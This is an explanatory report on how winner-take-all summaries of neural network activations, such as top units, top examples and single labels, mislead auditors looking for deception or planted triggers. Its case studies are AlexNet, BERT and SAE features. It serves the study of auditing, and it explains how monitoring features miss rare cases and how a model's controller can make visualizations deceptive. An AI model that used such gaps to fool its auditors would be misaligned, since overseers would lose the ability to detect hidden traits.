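# Winner-take-all summaries of neural network activations and how they mislead auditors

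## Reducing an activation to its largest part

A winner-take-all summary describes something spread over many parts of a neural network by its largest part alone. A researcher may report only the neuron that responds most strongly to a sentence, or only the twenty texts that activate a neuron most. Such summaries are common in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes by examining the numbers inside it.

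Auditors have the most at stake in these summaries. They may work inside or outside the laboratory that built a model, and they must decide from its internals whether it has a hidden or dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive users or a planted trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Nobody can read all of a large model's internals, so auditors work from summaries and are unlikely to see whatever the summaries omit.

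The name "winner-take-all" comes from neuroscience, where it describes one way a brain might read a population of neurons. Lisberger and Ferrera (1997), in *Vector Averaging for Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements Initiated by Two Moving Targets*, define it as the rule that the neuron with the largest response determines the output, and contrast it with vector averaging, in which every active neuron contributes. When they showed monkeys two spots moving in different directions, the monkeys' eyes first moved along a weighted average of the two, and very few responses fitted winner-take-all. The next layer of an artificial network also ordinarily computes from all the numbers it receives, even when a human reader looks only at the largest.

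### Activations, directions and features

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a language model, each layer computes one such list for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers also call a single number in the list an activation. In the simplest case, each number belongs to one neuron. The list can also be seen as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron, and researchers can measure how far the arrow extends along any direction, including directions that mix many neurons. Here, "unit" means anything that has one activation value per input, whether a neuron, a direction or one of the learned features described below. A unit "fires" on an input when its value passes some threshold, often zero.

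Brains and artificial neural networks mostly distribute information across many neurons, so a stimulus excites many neurons, each of which also responds to other stimuli. This makes a network harder to read than if each neuron stood for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

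One proposed explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons. The directions cannot all be at right angles, because there are too many of them, but they can come close, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Bricken and colleagues write an activation **x** as

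**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a fixed offset, each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(**x**) is the amount of that direction present.

Researchers find the directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of parts. Its first layer turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers and sets negative entries to zero, and its second layer approximates the original activation from what remains. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries, and the second penalty pushes most entries to exactly zero. Each entry is a feature, which the researchers hope will stand for one concept. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

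Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. So even the complete list of active features leaves out up to 35% of the variance, before anyone picks out the top one.

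### Four ways to keep only the largest item

Picture a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit, and write aᵢ(x) for the value of unit i on input x. A researcher who wants to know what the network makes of one input can go along its row and keep the largest entry:

i\* = argmax over i of aᵢ(x)

This is the top unit for an input, and it discards every other unit that was active. A researcher who wants to know what one unit does can go down its column:

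x\* = argmax over x of aᵢ(x)

A top-input summary of a unit keeps only the input on which the unit fired most strongly and discards all the others. In practice, people keep a few top examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with texts drawn from its top 20, though they also link to a larger random sample.

Summarizing a row finds the largest unit on one input, while summarizing a column finds the inputs that most activate one unit. People easily confuse the two because both lead to claims like "this is the legal-language feature". A unit that always ranks second will never appear in a row summary, however often it fires, but it still has top examples in its column. Comparing units within a row also assumes that they share a scale. Templeton and colleagues multiply each feature's value by the length of its decoder direction to put features on a common scale, but raw neurons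 don't necessarily share one.

Attribution is a different kind of reduction, in which the researcher estimates how much each unit contributed to the network's output and keeps the largest contributor. The size of a unit's activation is a poor guide to its contribution, because later layers may depend more on a small value than on a large one. The strongest evidence comes from intervention, in which the researcher changes a value inside the network and checks whether the output changes.

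Labelling usually comes last. A person or a language model looks at what survived the earlier steps and writes a short phrase for it, so the effects of the steps compound. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to 643 neurons from the visual cortex of macaques. They used a computer model of each neuron to screen 1.2 million images and kept the 15 that drove it most and the 15 that drove it least. A language model then condensed the captions of each set into one description, so the description of what excites a neuron rests on one image in 80,000. New images generated from these descriptions drove more than 96% of the simulated neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify strong stimuli, but it does not show how much of a neuron's ordinary, mid-range activity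 they account for.

Researchers reduce activations this way because SAEs have too many features for people to inspect by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual size of an SAE at between 16,384 and 262,144 features and calls manual inspection infeasible at that scale. Studies typically check around a hundred features by hand, which is 0.6% of the smallest of these SAEs and 0.04% of the largest. Templeton and colleagues' biggest SAE is far larger. About 65% of its features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but spending one minute on each of the others would still take one person about a century of full-time work. Researchers therefore use language models to write and score the feature labels. Kim and colleagues built their tool to bring people back into that process, and they name safety auditing as one of the downstream uses.

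### Five features at right angles

An invented example shows what a reader can lose by keeping only the largest part of an activation. Suppose a language model reads an email and exactly five features fire, with directions at right angles to one another. The strongest, with value 3, responds to polite business letters. The other four each have value 2 and respond to requests for secrecy, pressure to pay quickly, changed bank details and people posing as the boss.

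By Pythagoras, the squared length of the activation is 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 25. The top feature accounts for 9/25 of it, or 36%. The other four, all related to fraud, account for 64%. Someone who sees only the top feature correctly learns that the model is reading a business letter, but misses that most of the activation is about fraud.

The result also depends on how the dictionary divides concepts into features. A concept can lose first place because a finer dictionary splits it across several features. Here, the activation extends 3 units along the business-letter direction, but 4 units (the square root of 16) along the direction that points equally along all four of the smaller features. If the SAE had learned a single fraud feature in this second direction, fraud would have ranked first with 64%, with no change to the language model. Kim and colleagues describe such "feature splitting",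 in which several features share one concept.

In real activations, features with a common theme may well have overlapping directions, which makes their sum longer than it would be without the overlap. If each pair of the four fraud features had a moderate cosine similarity of 0.25, the squared length of the whole activation would rise from 25 to 37, and the business-letter feature's share of it would fall to 24%.

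Squared length is a doubtful measure of importance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some models one component dominates the activations, and that an SAE can reconstruct this component accurately while making substantial errors in everything else. Selecting the features whose removal has the largest effect does not solve the problem, because it often picks features that help reconstruct the dominant component and that change when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. The 36% share in the example therefore shows only that the top feature accounts for a minority of the activation's squared length. Interventions are needed to determine whether the business letter or the fraud governs the model's reply.

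### Label coverage and hit rate

A summary that ends in a label can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own measure. Label coverage is the share of the inputs on which a unit fires that the label describes. Hit rate is the share of the inputs the label describes on which the unit fires. In symbols:

label coverage = P(label fits | unit fires)

hit rate = P(unit fires | label fits)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example in which a neuron is tested on six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

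| Label | Label coverage | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% |
| cat | 33% | 100% |
| pet | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% |

If a unit responds to pets, label coverage cannot distinguish the correct label "pet" from the broader "animal", and hit rate cannot distinguish it from the narrower "cat". The same problem occurs in real networks. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with a known best label and doubled the label's set by adding random inputs. Label coverage fell for none of the units. When they instead deleted half the set, the hit rate fell for only 46% of units on average. A very common check, showing people a unit's top examples and asking whether the label fits, measures only label coverage, and only for the unit's highest activations, so it can miss labels that are too broad.

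A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can easily be too narrow. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. A label can also be too broad, when all the top examples share a property with many inputs that don't activate the feature.

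Precision and recall swap meanings depending on whether the label is treated as predicting the neuron's activity or the neuron's activity as predicting the label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Oikarinen and colleagues do the same, but they point out that the choice is arbitrary and that others, including Zhou and colleagues in a 2015 study of image networks, treat the unit as a detector of the concept.

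| Measure | If the label predicts the unit | If the unit predicts the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Label coverage | recall | precision |
| Hit rate | precision | recall |

"Sensitivity" usually means recall, so it is ambiguous in the same way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses it for the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. This is a hit rate, with the example texts used in place of a written label. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for whether the concept is reliably present when the feature fires, which is label coverage. In statistics, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. The rest of this report uses "label coverage" and "hit rate" in place of all these terms, even when describing papers that use the others.

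The two measures matter to an auditor for different reasons. Suppose the auditor runs a feature labeled "harmful requests", an example that Tian and colleagues use, over a large set of conversations. If label coverage is low, many of the alarms are false. A low hit rate means that the feature misses many harmful requests, so its failure to fire is weak evidence that a conversation was harmless. The auditor can read a false alarm and dismiss it, but a missed conversation is never flagged for review. Top examples do not help with misses because, as Tian and colleagues observe, the inputs on which a feature fires cannot show what it fails to do.

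Even a label with perfect scores on both measures describes only which inputs activate a unit. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. They warn against reading much into the existence of these features alone, since a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without lying to anyone.

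## The butterfly unit in AlexNet

AlexNet is an image network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, one of which is the Monarch butterfly. One of its hidden units (a unit in a layer between input and output) goes by the name fc6.1199. It looks like a Monarch detector to anyone who checks the 60 images that excite it most, because 59 of them show Monarchs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, also measured how the unit responds to all the other images, and found that it is a poor detector of Monarchs. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture.)

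Gale and colleagues re-measured many units this way, including units in other image networks that earlier researchers had called object detectors. They took their approach from signal detection, which psychologists use to score how well a listener reports a faint tone. A good listener responds when the tone is there and stays quiet when it isn't. Gale and colleagues concluded that, by this standard, the networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. These networks are now old, and the company Goodfire argued in 2026 that single neurons in newer image networks are legible. But people still choose top examples in much the same way, and the measurements of the butterfly unit show what people can miss by relying on those examples.

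### Two measures of selectivity

The claim that image networks contain object detectors goes back to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained a network to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries, and asked whether its units had learned to recognise objects that nobody had labelled for it. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly from a pool of about 200,000, cut each image down to the region that activated the unit, and showed the set to paid online workers. A worker named the theme of the set and marked the images that did not fit it. The unit's "precision" was the share of images that fitted. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

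Gale and colleagues used a version that needs no workers. It is the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belongs to a single class, which for fc6.1199 is 59/60, or 98%. Both versions measure how many images the label fits only among the 60 that activate the unit most. The workers also chose their theme after seeing the images, which makes a high score easier to reach.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a measure that takes in every image. For each class they computed the unit's mean activation over all images of that class. Then they compared the highest of these means with the mean over all the other classes:

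selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the mean activation for the class that excites the unit most, and μ_−max is the mean for the rest. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it is active for only one class. Gale and colleagues call this class-conditional mean activity selectivity. Morcos and colleagues themselves note the limitation that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low score.

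A high selectivity score can mislead too. A hypothetical unit might output 1 for every Monarch, 1 for one in twenty of all other images, and 0 for the rest. Its mean activation would be 1 for Monarchs and 0.05 for other images, so its selectivity would be 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. Gale and colleagues' image set held 721,536 images, of which 1,241 were Monarchs. The unit would fire on every Monarch and on about 36,000 other images, so only about 3% of the images that activate it would be Monarchs. Its score is still high because the formula compares the two averages without accounting for how many images are in each group.

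### More silent Monarchs than top Monarchs

The top 60 images for fc6.1199 include 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs. If the unit counts as firing only when its activation is at least as high as for the 60th image, its hit rate for Monarchs is 5%. Another 72 Monarchs, more than appear among the top images, give it an activation of exactly zero.

Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but lets in other images much faster. Even at the best threshold, about 99% of the images above it are not Monarchs.

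Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. One is the share of non-Monarchs on which the unit fires, which is the usual meaning. The other is the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs, or one minus label coverage, and the 99% figure is of this kind. From here on, "false alarm rate" has only its usual meaning.

The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose exactly 99% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs, and all 1,241 Monarchs are above it. Then about 123,000 other images are also above it, which is 17% of the non-Monarchs. The unit would still be below the threshold for the other 83%.

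This is the base-rate effect. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and π for the share of all images that show the thing sought. Then

label coverage = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

When π is small, false alarms outnumber hits even at a low false alarm rate, because that rate applies to so many images. In the table, a unit's hit rate is fixed at 90% and its false alarm rate at 10%, and only the frequency of its target varies.

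| How common the target is | Share of firings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 581 (Monarchs in the image set) | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

At the Monarchs' base rate, if a unit fired on every Monarch and on more than 0.17% of the other images, more than half of its firings would be wrong.

The same arithmetic explains much of the disagreement over whether object detectors exist. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in a scene-recognition network as an airplane detector, though the network was never given airplane labels. They tested it on ImageNet, the set of photographs in 1,000 classes used to train AlexNet. A simple threshold on the unit separated the two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the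 hit rate and the share of other images correctly rejected, so it doesn't depend on how common airplanes are. If the unit is equally accurate on airplanes and other images, and all the classes are equally common, airplanes are 1 image in 500. Only about 1.2% of the images above the threshold would then show an airplane, so the unit would fail by Gale and colleagues' standard.

Both sides' calculations are correct. Balanced accuracy is a good test of whether a unit carries information about airplanes, and this one plainly does. Someone who sees the unit fire and wants to know whether the picture contains an airplane needs label coverage at the real base rate. Auditors are usually in this position, and what they look for is often rare. If one conversation in 10,000 involved deception, and a feature fired on 90% of those conversations and 10% of honest ones, fewer than one in a thousand of its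 alarms would be correct. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the auditor might then get the same result as with the butterfly unit's top 60, where nearly every alarm is correct but 95% of the cases are missed.

Still, Monarchs are 0.17% of the images and 98% of the 60 that activate the butterfly unit most, which can't be an accident. No single unit has to be accurate, since the sixth layer has 4,096 units and the next layer can combine them. "Monarch" may also be the wrong label. If the unit responded to a certain pattern of orange and black, it would do badly on a test for Monarchs but might do well on a test for the pattern. In that case, the person who labeled it "Monarch" after looking at 60 images would still have been wrong.

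### Removing the unit

Another way to defend selective units is to show that the network depends on them. Morcos and colleagues tested this by fixing one unit at a time at zero and measuring the damage to the whole network. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a network trained on small colour photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units, or looking for the inputs that excite a unit most, may be misleading.

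Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of damage. A network with 365 classes can lose most of its ability to recognize one of them while its average accuracy hardly changes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in the worst-hit class.

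The largest drop among 365 classes is itself a winner-take-all number. Each class had only 200 test images, so some class would show a drop by chance even after a harmless change. Zhou, Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by also removing random directions, each a mixture of many units. The largest drop was smaller than when they removed real units, so the effect is more than noise.

Bau and colleagues provide the best evidence for the reply. They tested how well a network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, with chance at 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in one layer, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered this to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy across all classes. When they kept only those 20 units, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts. The pattern held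 on average across all 365 classes.

The network uses its selective units, and the themes people see in those units' top images often help explain which classes lose accuracy when the units are removed. A short list of units can also account for most of a network's ability on one class. But Bau and colleagues chose their 20 units by intervention rather than by size of activation, and a winner-take-all summary lists only one unit. The top four of the 20 account for 17.4 of the 31.4 points by which the intact network beat chance, so even a summary listing all four would omit nearly half of that margin.

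The removal experiments do not justify the label, because a unit can matter a great deal to the recognition of Monarchs and still fire mostly on other things. They also do not make up for a low hit rate. Setting fc6.1199 to zero changes nothing for the 72 Monarchs that already give it an activation of zero, so the unit contributes nothing to how the network classifies those pictures.

A unit's preferred class also does not reliably show which class depends on it most. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity or similar attributes, which class would suffer most if the unit were removed. It was right 38% to 39% of the time, far more often than guessing among 365 classes would be.

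How much a network relies on a single unit also depends on how it was trained. Zhou, Sun and colleagues retrained their network with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training (here half of those in one layer). Information about each class then spread across the layer, and removing any one unit did much less harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removal experiments can show only whether a trained network relies on selective units, not whether it needed to learn them.

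### Images made to excite a unit

A researcher can also construct an image that strongly activates a unit instead of searching a dataset for one. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, usually with a penalty on unnatural-looking results. This approximates the top input over all possible images, whereas a dataset search finds the top input only among the images in the dataset.

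Gale and colleagues asked people to judge images synthesised in this way, and people interpreted them consistently for under 5% of the hidden units. This test is hard because viewers have to recognise an object unaided. Borowski and colleagues (2020) used an easier test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people some images that strongly excite a unit and asked which of two new images would also excite it. People were right 82% of the time when guided by synthesised images, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images are informative. But they were right 92% of the time when guided by ordinary photographs that excite the unit, which the experimenters had intended as a simple baseline.

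Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a unit to fire. A synthesised image might show the cause, whereas a photograph of a dog leaves open whether the head or the grass matters. Participants predicted which of two covered patches in a picture would change the unit's activation more. Those who had seen synthesised images did not do substantially better than those who had seen simpler kinds of example.

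The 82% and 92% come from choices in which the right answer was an image that strongly activates the unit. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the human judge with a program that picks whichever new image looks most like the unit's top examples. Its accuracy fell as the new images' activations moved toward the middle of the unit's range. This happened for single neurons and for directions that mix several neurons, though the directions were easier to predict throughout. The program only roughly approximates a human judge, but the decline is what one would expect if top examples mainly help predict other top examples.

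Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They consider a researcher who knows which images excite a unit most and least, and the unit's activation on each. They ask how well that researcher can predict the unit's activation f(x) on another image x.

The researcher can always guess halfway between the two known values, and this guess is never off by more than half the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and the same two values for which the method is off by at least half the range on some input. The researcher cannot tell which of the two units they are studying. They also cannot reliably tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

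To see why, let x be the brightness of a picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and compare a unit that computes f(x) = x with one that computes f(x) = x²⁰. Both give 0 for black and 1 for white, so they have the same extreme images. But at a brightness of 0.8, the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.01. Knowing that the activation always rises with brightness would not distinguish them, since this is true of both. Knowing that the unit's graph is a straight line would help, because two points determine a line. With two or more inputs, even knowing that the unit is linear is not enough.

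This theorem concerns what a researcher can guarantee in the worst case, and the units that training produces may be more predictable than that. People in Borowski and colleagues' experiment predicted activations much better than chance. The theorem does rule out inferring a unit's ordinary behaviour from its maximum alone. That inference needs a further premise about how the unit behaves below its maximum, which researchers can only get by examining the unit's behaviour there.

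Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary trained network, in which each unit of the final layer stands for a known class. If a synthesised cat image explained how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. But in about the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a synthesised image were no more like those from photographs of its own class than the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The resemblance rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to explore a network and form hypotheses, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. Synthesised images also have a serious drawback for an outside auditor, because someone who controls a network can make them misleading while hardly changing how the network treats ordinary photographs.

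### From the tennis court to the tennis ball

One way to avoid looking only at the maximum is to produce images at every level of activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, using features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder finds in DINOv3, a recent image model from Meta. They argue that searching a finite dataset for images leads to "winner-takes-most" behaviour, in which a few extreme examples come to stand for the whole feature.

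Their method starts from p(x), the distribution of natural images, and tilts it towards images that excite the feature:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0 the formula gives ordinary images. At β = 1, each extra point of activation makes an image about 2.7 times as likely as it would otherwise be, and larger values of β shift the samples towards higher activations. The tilt excludes no images, whereas a fixed cut-off discards everything below it, and a slight change in the cut-off can alter which images represent the feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, the tilted distribution stays at least as close to natural images as the one left by a cut-off.

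Nobody can write down p(x) for real photographs, so the method uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the method also adjusts the picture slightly to increase the feature's activation.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested the pictures on 100 features. Four human raters, who did not know which method had produced each set of four images, scored how clearly the set showed a shared concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for a method that optimises pixels directly and 1.95 for one that works through text prompts. Unfortunately, the blinded comparison did not include plain photographs from the dataset, which beat synthesised images in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. The pictures also reflect the diffusion model's biases. The automatic quality scores fell when a model trained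 only on faces replaced the original.

Producing a picture takes 96 seconds on a high-end processor, while searching the whole dataset for one feature's top images takes over an hour. But a single pass through the dataset can record the activations of every feature, and it can keep images from the middle of each feature's activation range as easily as from the top.

One feature shows what examples from the middle of the activation range can add. At low activations, the generated pictures contain green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball or only a faint one. As the activation rises, a tennis ball appears and becomes prominent, and the surroundings begin to vary. A person who labelled this feature from its strongest examples would call it "tennis ball" and could not explain its weaker responses to courts. Zhou, Luo and colleagues present this as a single illustrative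 case, and the pictures are generated, so the example does not show how often real photographs of empty courts activate the feature. An auditor could find out by drawing photographs at random from each part of the feature's range and counting how many contain a ball.

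## Neuron 221 in BERT

An auditor who samples from every part of a unit's range still has to choose a collection of inputs to sample from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much can depend on that choice. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns sentences into lists of numbers rather than writing text. Other programs can use these numbers, for example to sort or compare the sentences.

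In a set of Quora questions, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, the neuron's top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

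Any one of these lists would support a confident label, and a researcher who used only one corpus (a collection of texts) would have no reason to doubt it. In pilot experiments on one dataset, Bolukbasi and colleagues found what seemed to be clear meanings for many neurons, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried another dataset. They call this effect an "interpretability illusion" and report that many other neurons behave like neuron 221.

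### Neurons and random directions

To measure the effect, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they took the list of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a special marker in front of the sentence, and treated each position in the list as a neuron. They also drew random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and ranked the sentences by how far their lists extended along each direction.

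The researchers then read sentences in sets of ten and looked for patterns, which could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron or for a random direction, and others were ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it held top sentences or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
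|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

A neuron's top ten was almost six times as likely as a random draw to show an agreed pattern, so top-ten lists are far from arbitrary. But the most important result is that it was no more likely to show one than the top ten for a random direction. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. A researcher who finds a coherent top ten has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the unit is special.

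The samples are small, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. By a standard calculation, these results are compatible with a true advantage for neurons of almost 20 percentage points. But the gap between either group and the random draws is much too large to be due to chance.

Random directions may also carry some meaning. If BERT stores concepts along directions that mix many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, then a single neuron is a somewhat arbitrary direction too, and both neurons and random directions will partly line up with several concepts. The tie between them would then be evidence against treating neurons as units of meaning, as well as against top-ten lists. Either way, a coherent list does not show that a unit stands for the one concept a reader sees in the list.

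Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average is probably based on few neurons, since the published results include only 25 neuron sets in total.

### Why arbitrary directions look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation for the illusion is much like the reason a country's ten northernmost towns may well share a dialect. The towns are probably close together, but that doesn't make latitude a measure of dialect. The ten towns furthest to the south-west would probably share a dialect too, and the ten northernmost towns of another country would share a different one.

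Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. When the researchers compared the same neuron's ten highest-activating sentences in two corpora, the two ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any of the ten from the other. Merging those two corpora would produce a top ten drawn entirely from one of them, so merging does not by itself remove the problem.

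Within each region, nearby sentences resemble each other. The sentences furthest out in any direction often come from the same neighbourhood, so they have something in common whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, the researchers measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another and to their nearest neighbours in the full space. They then scored the overlap between the two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant overall, but not in either Wikipedia corpus alone. Both scores are very low, so the result only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that the patterns come primarily from such neighbourhoods.

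A few odd sentences also rank in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of all the top-ten places. The three most frequent questions all concern songs or television and contain nested quotation marks, much like the song questions for neuron 221. Part of that neuron's apparent meaning may therefore reflect which Quora questions are most unusual. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%, of questions, so outliers do not fully explain it.

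The last cause is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. But imagined patterns cannot explain the main result, because the same annotators, who did not know which sets were random, agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random draws.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept becomes steadily more common along some direction, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept does this only in the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept has no such direction, but its examples form a cluster, as sentences about mathematics might.

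They tested for the two kinds that have directions by using words as stand-ins for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into fifths, and checked whether a word's frequency consistently rose or fell across the fifths. In Quora, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Five different frequencies can come in 120 orders, and only two of those are steady trends, so a steady trend would appear by chance 1.7% of the time.

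| Corpora in which the trend had to be steady | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 23% to 30% |
| Two | 7% to 11% |
| Three | 3% to 4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Steady trends are common within a corpus, but only about a third of those in one corpus also appear in a given second one. The two corpora from Wikipedia agreed most. Some of the agreement must not be due to chance, because if trends in two corpora were unrelated, only half of the shared ones would run in the same direction, and in every pair of corpora about 80% or more did.

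BERT has some global directions, but they seem to have little to do with the topics that annotators named. A quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are" showed steady trends most often.

This test found the global directions because it used each neuron's whole range. Top-ten lists could easily miss them. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that mixes ten global concepts, in a dataset where every sentence expresses exactly one concept. Its top ten might contain one sentence for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern. Top-ten lists can therefore hide several general concepts that exist, as well as suggest one where there is none.

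### Later models and mixed corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one list of numbers per sentence, taken from the last layer of BERT, now an old model. They looked at two earlier layers only informally, and believe the illusion occurs there too. Later work on neurons mostly concerns units inside a layer. Each of these units passes separately through a non-linear function, which distinguishes it from an arbitrary mixture of units. The numbers in BERT's output list go through no comparable step, which may be one reason they did no better than random directions.

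Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, avoided having to choose a corpus by constructing artificial inputs, much as others had synthesised images. They tested 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers. On average, the artificial input for a neuron produced more than 30 times the activation of the real word that activated it most, and these inputs did not closely resemble any word. An input came close in meaning to a real word only when it was optimised for 250 to 450 neurons together. The artificial inputs are very unlike anything BERT normally receives, so they are poor evidence of what a neuron does with ordinary text, but they do suggest that single neurons in BERT do not stand for single words.

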